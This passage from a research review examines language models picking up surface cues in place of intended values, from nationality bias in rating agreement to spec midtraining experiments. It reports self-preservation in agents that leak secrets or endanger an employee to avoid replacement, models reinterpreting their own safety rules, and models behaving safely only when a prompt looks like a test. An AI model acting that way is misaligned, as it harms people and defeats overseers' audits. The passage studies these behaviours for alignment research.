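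Larger models did slightly worse overall, although not in every family. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters chose by the deeper value 24% of the time, compared with 37% for the 8-billion version, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40% and its smaller version 34%. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. Explicitly telling them to choose by the deeper value raised the average to only 33%.

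When Ashkinaze and colleagues named the values that the options represented, the models could accurately match each option to its value. They seem to struggle with working out from a series of choices which value the user cares about.

People who were told which value a user preferred predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. But they didn't have to infer the value from examples, so this figure doesn't show how well people would do on the models' test. Someone who has watched a user choose an adaptable tool 40 times might reasonably predict that the user will choose an adaptable tool again. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that choosing by the value isn't always the right answer, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the scores.

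The benchmark's perfect overlap between value and feature is also unusual. Real users sometimes choose a harmless tool that doesn't adapt, and one such choice would count against the simpler explanation. In the coin game, misplacing the coin in a small share of levels was enough to change what agents learned. The benchmark doesn't show whether a few mixed examples would do the same for a language model.

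This is good evidence that the tested models infer other people's preferences from surface features when the examples are ambiguous. But the newest of these models dates from April 2025, and current models have had much more training in reasoning, so the effect may now be smaller or larger. The benchmark also has the model predict what a particular user would choose, based on examples in the prompt. It doesn't train the model on those examples or test what the model itself would do, so a low score isn't evidence that the model's own values are shallow.

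### The same text by a different author

A model's judgements are easier to test with an identity swap, because researchers can change the stated author without changing the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, from healthcare to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with each statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with different stated authors, such as "a person from France" or another language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

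When no author was given, the four models' agreement with one another's statements was usually above 90%. Agreement fell in all four when the stated author was a person from China. Across all topics, the largest drop was about 6 points, for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, two of the models had much larger drops.

| Model | Change in agreement on international politics when the author is "a person from China" |
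|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

One statement was that the world should recognise Taiwan as an independent state. Deepseek Reasoner rated it at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2 similarly rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% for an unspecified person and 0% for an American, because the proposal didn't match the American system.

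Germani and Spitale conclude from such cases that the models weren't expressing hostility to a nationality. They suspect that the models use a shortcut, treating people as sharing their government's views and marking down texts that don't fit. Results on other topics partly support this. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. It also gave two pro-independence statements 50% with no author named and 0% when told that it had written them.

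Nationality helps predict whether someone holds a view, but it isn't evidence about whether the view is correct. Asking a model whether it agrees with a view is closer to asking whether the view is correct. The models' responses seem to conflate the two questions, much as a model might use a misleading function name to predict what a program returns. If a company used a language model to moderate posts or rank essays, the results would vary with nationality, which shouldn't matter.

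This is the strongest evidence in the area because the same texts appeared under every author label, so the label must have caused the difference. The tests that swapped names in factual tasks could not always establish that. However, the striking cases are selected examples, and many of the average effects are small. Telling the models that an unnamed person or an unnamed language model had written the text changed their agreement by less than 1 point. The four models are also old by now, and on international politics the most affected was nearly ten times as sensitive as the least affected, so a current model may not behave like any of them.

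### Measured preferences among people by country

If a label changes how a model judges an argument, it might also change how the model values a person. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured this by asking models to choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. From many such choices, the researchers fitted a utility for *N* lives in country *X*:

*U*<sub>X</sub>(*N*) = *a*<sub>X</sub> ln(*N*) + *b*<sub>X</sub>.

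They then calculated "exchange rates", the number of lives in one country that a model treats as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o placed lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

The formula can turn a slight preference into a dramatic exchange rate. If *a* is the same for countries *X* and *Y*, then *N* lives in *X* have the same utility as *M* lives in *Y* when

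*M*/*N* = e<sup>(*b*<sub>X</sub> − *b*<sub>Y</sub>)/*a*</sup>.

Suppose *b* is 0.5 higher for country *X* than for country *Y*. If *a* is 0.5, one life in *X* counts as much as 2.7 lives in *Y*. If *a* is 0.1, so the model's choices depend little on the number of lives, one life in *X* counts as much as 148 in *Y*. The preference between countries is the same in both cases. An extreme exchange rate may therefore reflect low sensitivity to quantity more than a strong preference between countries.

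Forcing a model to choose can also create a ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with the same countries in two formats. GPT-4o valued lives in all the countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, but ranked them when the researchers removed that option. Uneven forced choices don't necessarily mean that the neutral answer concealed a belief that some lives are worth more. A person who thinks two charities are equally good may still always tick the one that comes first alphabetically.

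The forced choices are partly predictable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. For countries, the rankings correctly predicted an average of 93.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Brown and Young's maze agents were almost as consistent, so consistency doesn't show that a ranking has much to do with values. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between the preferences models express in these choices and how they behave.

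*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's order of preference among countries also changes with its deployment context. A ranking that changes in this way is unlikely to be a fixed value of the model, although it could still affect the model's decisions within a given context.

It is unclear what models infer from a country's name in these choices. Writing about charity often describes help for people in poor countries, so a model might treat the name as a sign of need. Researchers could test this by stating the age, income and health of the people in each country. The ranking would disappear if the model had been using nationality as a proxy for these circumstances, but remain if the name itself was influencing the choice. These studies show that country names can influence a forced choice, but they give much weaker support to the idea that models value some nationalities more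 than others.

### One set of cheeses, two sets of values

To find out what training has done to a model's own values, researchers have to train the model on ambiguous examples and see how it behaves in other situations. A guess about a user or a rating of an essay doesn't show this. Li and colleagues used this method in their cheese experiment to find out whether developers can decide what a model learns from such examples by first teaching it the reasons behind them.

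Developers often write a model spec, a document that describes how they want a model to behave, and then train the model on conversations that follow it. **Model spec midtraining** adds an earlier stage that trains the model on many invented documents that discuss the spec, written as reports, reviews or forum posts.

In the experiment, the conversations expressed tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes are consistent with a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or just a liking for certain cheeses. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B was first trained on documents that attributed the tastes to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to loyalty to America. Both were then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American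 positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents did more than explain a taste in cheese. Of the 6,400 in the pro-America set, Li and colleagues filed 1,400 under the heading "Core Nationalistic Philosophy". Training on these could make a model more pro-American regardless of what it later learned about cheese. To check this, Li and colleagues trained models on the documents without the cheese conversations. These models generalised less well than models trained on both.

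Baines and colleagues later ran a version of the experiment on six models, with all the combinations of documents and cheese. Let *T* be how strongly a model expresses the value. If the documents determine what the model learns from the cheese, the two together should add more than the sum of their separate effects:

*T*(both) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither) > 0.

Suppose a model favours affordable things 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% after training on the documents, 45% after training on the cheese examples and 65% after both. The documents add 20 points whether or not the model also trains on the cheese examples, so the formula gives zero. In that case, the documents would have taught the value directly instead of changing what the model learned from the cheese examples.

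| Model | Affordability | Pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
| Gemma | **+0.115** | +0.043 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

The numbers in bold are clearly above zero. Only Granite showed the combined effect clearly for both values. Llama, the model family used in the original experiment, showed it for America but not for affordability.

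In Llama and OLMo, models trained only on the cheese conversations favoured affordability at least as much as those also trained on the affordability documents, so the documents added nothing to the final result. In Qwen, the documents raised the preference for affordability equally with or without the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct parts of the original method, so some of the variation may be accidental. Still, the original result seems to depend a good deal on the model and the value.

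### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. They had models act as a company's email agent. While reading the messages, the agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Earlier research had found that language models sometimes take such actions.

The spec for this experiment explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training conversations were short and included no tools, emails or threats of replacement, so the model had to apply the principles in a very different situation.

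| Share of misaligned actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| After training on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| After documents and conversations | 5% | 7% |

Using both the documents and the conversations worked far better than using either alone. Documents followed by conversations without written reasoning also did better than conversations with written reasoning. This could help developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning and don't want to train it to write reasoning that merely looks good.

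The advantage shrank with more training on written reasoning. Li and colleagues varied the number of reasoned conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many conversations to reach a given result. With the most conversations, however, both methods brought misaligned actions close to zero, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped. It is therefore unclear whether the method would add anything to the much heavier reasoning training of frontier models.

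Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the spec. They measured what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this appeared in 20% of cases with a bare list of five rules, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2% when they instead explained the values behind the original five. A model that has learned only the wording of a rule can find a reading that permits what the rule was meant to prevent. Explaining the values seems to leave fewer such readings, although more detailed rules also helped.

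### A few examples of the wrong kind

If midtraining gave a model a firm understanding of the intended values, a few bad examples shouldn't undo it. Baines and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the conversations with ones that contradicted the spec. With 2% contrary conversations, misaligned actions in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents, so midtraining did offer protection. But with 20% contrary conversations, the model trained on the documents was back at 67%, about where it had started. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting level only when 80% of the conversations were contrary.

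In the researchers' main experiment, a few conflicting examples reversed a model's motive. The experiment used an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter by considering each crew's qualifications and how recently it has worked. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The model then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both rules picked the same crew. After that, the researchers gave it cases in which the rules picked different crews.

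GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter in 90% of these cases if it had read the charter documents. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 training assignments so that the cheapest crew won, contrary to the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In the opposite experiment, a model that had read about cheap crews chose them 46% of the time, down from 92%.

Nothing in the training marked the contrary examples as mistakes. They were the only assignments that distinguished the two rules, so switching to price helped the model fit all its training data. Developers who rely on ambiguous training therefore have to make sure that the rare examples that distinguish the rules favor the intended one.

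The model's statements changed much less than its choices. After the 164 altered examples, it retained its knowledge of the charter, and it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. An evaluator who only talked to the model would have missed the change. Testing its values required giving it crews to choose between.

Even without contrary examples, the models only partly followed rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later training. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven deciding clauses in that training. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Some of what looks like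 an understanding of principles may therefore come from examples in the documents.

The type of training also mattered. When the team replaced demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, another Gemma model mostly chose the cheap crew, with or without the charter documents. When it reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter to narrow down the crews and then picked the cheapest anyway. OpenAI similarly found that the effects of midtraining tend to fade during reasoning training.

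### Gemini and the question "What is 1+1?"

Most of these models are small by current standards. In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, to give it traits such as standing by a well-founded opinion when a user pushes back. The researchers used invented documents and conversations that displayed the traits. They then tested the model on four kinds of unfamiliar situation, including the email agent and a long exchange with a client with delusions who wants a therapist to confirm them.

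The conversations improved results on all four tests, by varying amounts. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations. The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities.

Some of those early attempts also gave a clear example of a model learning a surface pattern instead of a value. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote examples of the model doing this. Each example was sensible, but the training data contained hardly anything else, and the model began to ask for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" The researchers explain that when a trait is appropriate in almost every example in a dataset, a model that always shows the trait fits the data as well as one that shows it only when appropriate.

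As in the coin game, the remedy is to add cases where the two rules give different results, in this case clear questions with direct answers. The team mixed in ordinary training conversations and set up a language model to search the dataset for recurring patterns before training starts.

Using the procedure, the team found that more than a fifth of the conversations opened by validating the user's emotions. They suspected that this habit led the model to validate delusions as well, so they retrained it without those conversations. The retrained model opened this way in 20% of its answers instead of 26%, but it did no better or worse with the deluded client. A model can therefore learn a surface pattern from its examples without that pattern causing the behaviour that matters.

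The models also learned to name the traits before they reliably acted on them. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar difference between two kinds of training. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed their behaviour on a later task measuring gender bias. Models trained on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed their opinions on those subjects, but not their behaviour on later tasks. It seems easier to change what a model believes or can recite than what it does.

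### A preference for the word "grapefruit"

Preference training can also attach importance to a feature that has no value. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs of this inside Qwen3-8B. They first found a direction in the model's activations that tracks whether the model is on the way to success. They took conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, and subtracted the model's average activations before it satisfied the rule from its average activations afterwards. Pushing the activations along this direction made Qwen3-8B more confident, and it corrected itself less often in mathematics and wrote fewer explanatory comments in its code.

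The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The chosen word had the highest internal value on a list in 21% of trials before this training, about chance level, and in 36.2% afterwards. When the researchers asked some of these models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Other words had no such effect, and models that had learned to avoid a word showed the opposite effect.

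A meaningless cue from preference training thus changed how the model handled an unrelated task. This is small but direct evidence that what training rewards can affect a model's behavior more widely than anyone intended. It isn't evidence that the model wants grapefruit, because Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as confidence in the current course of action, and increasing it on one of the options in the user's message did not make the model choose that option more often.

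### Safe behaviour that depended on style

The closest example of a trained value that depends on who is asking is an experiment in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely when the style signalled a test and unsafely when it matched ordinary use, so they relied on how a prompt was written instead of whether the request was harmful.

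A model can use writing style as a proxy for identity. A professional auditor may write in formal, complete sentences, while an ordinary user writes casually and makes typos. A model that refuses harmful requests only when they are written formally would pass the audit and then help a user who makes the same request casually. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. According to IBM Research, they found the behaviour by chance, were rewarded for it and did it more often.

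However, the researchers deliberately built this loophole into the training. Their result shows that refusals can come to depend on style when training rewards it, but does not show how often ordinary training creates such a link. The accidental patterns that Murray and colleagues traced in a public dataset make it plausible that some weaker links arise unplanned. Style also indicates a type of person rather than an individual. None of these experiments produced an assistant that behaved well only for the particular people who had rated it, which would be a closer match to the network that recognises its patients.

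There is evidence that a model's own trained values rest on surface cues, but most of it comes from situations researchers constructed. The examples of the cheese, the ships and the prompt styles show that training can leave open what a behaviour is based on, and that small details then decide it. They don't show what decides it in the assistants people use.

For refusals, at least, developers could directly check whether a model responds to the harm in a request. They can write the same harmful request as an auditor would and as a hurried user would, and do the same with a harmless request. If it does, the model should refuse both versions of the harmful request and answer both versions of the harmless one.
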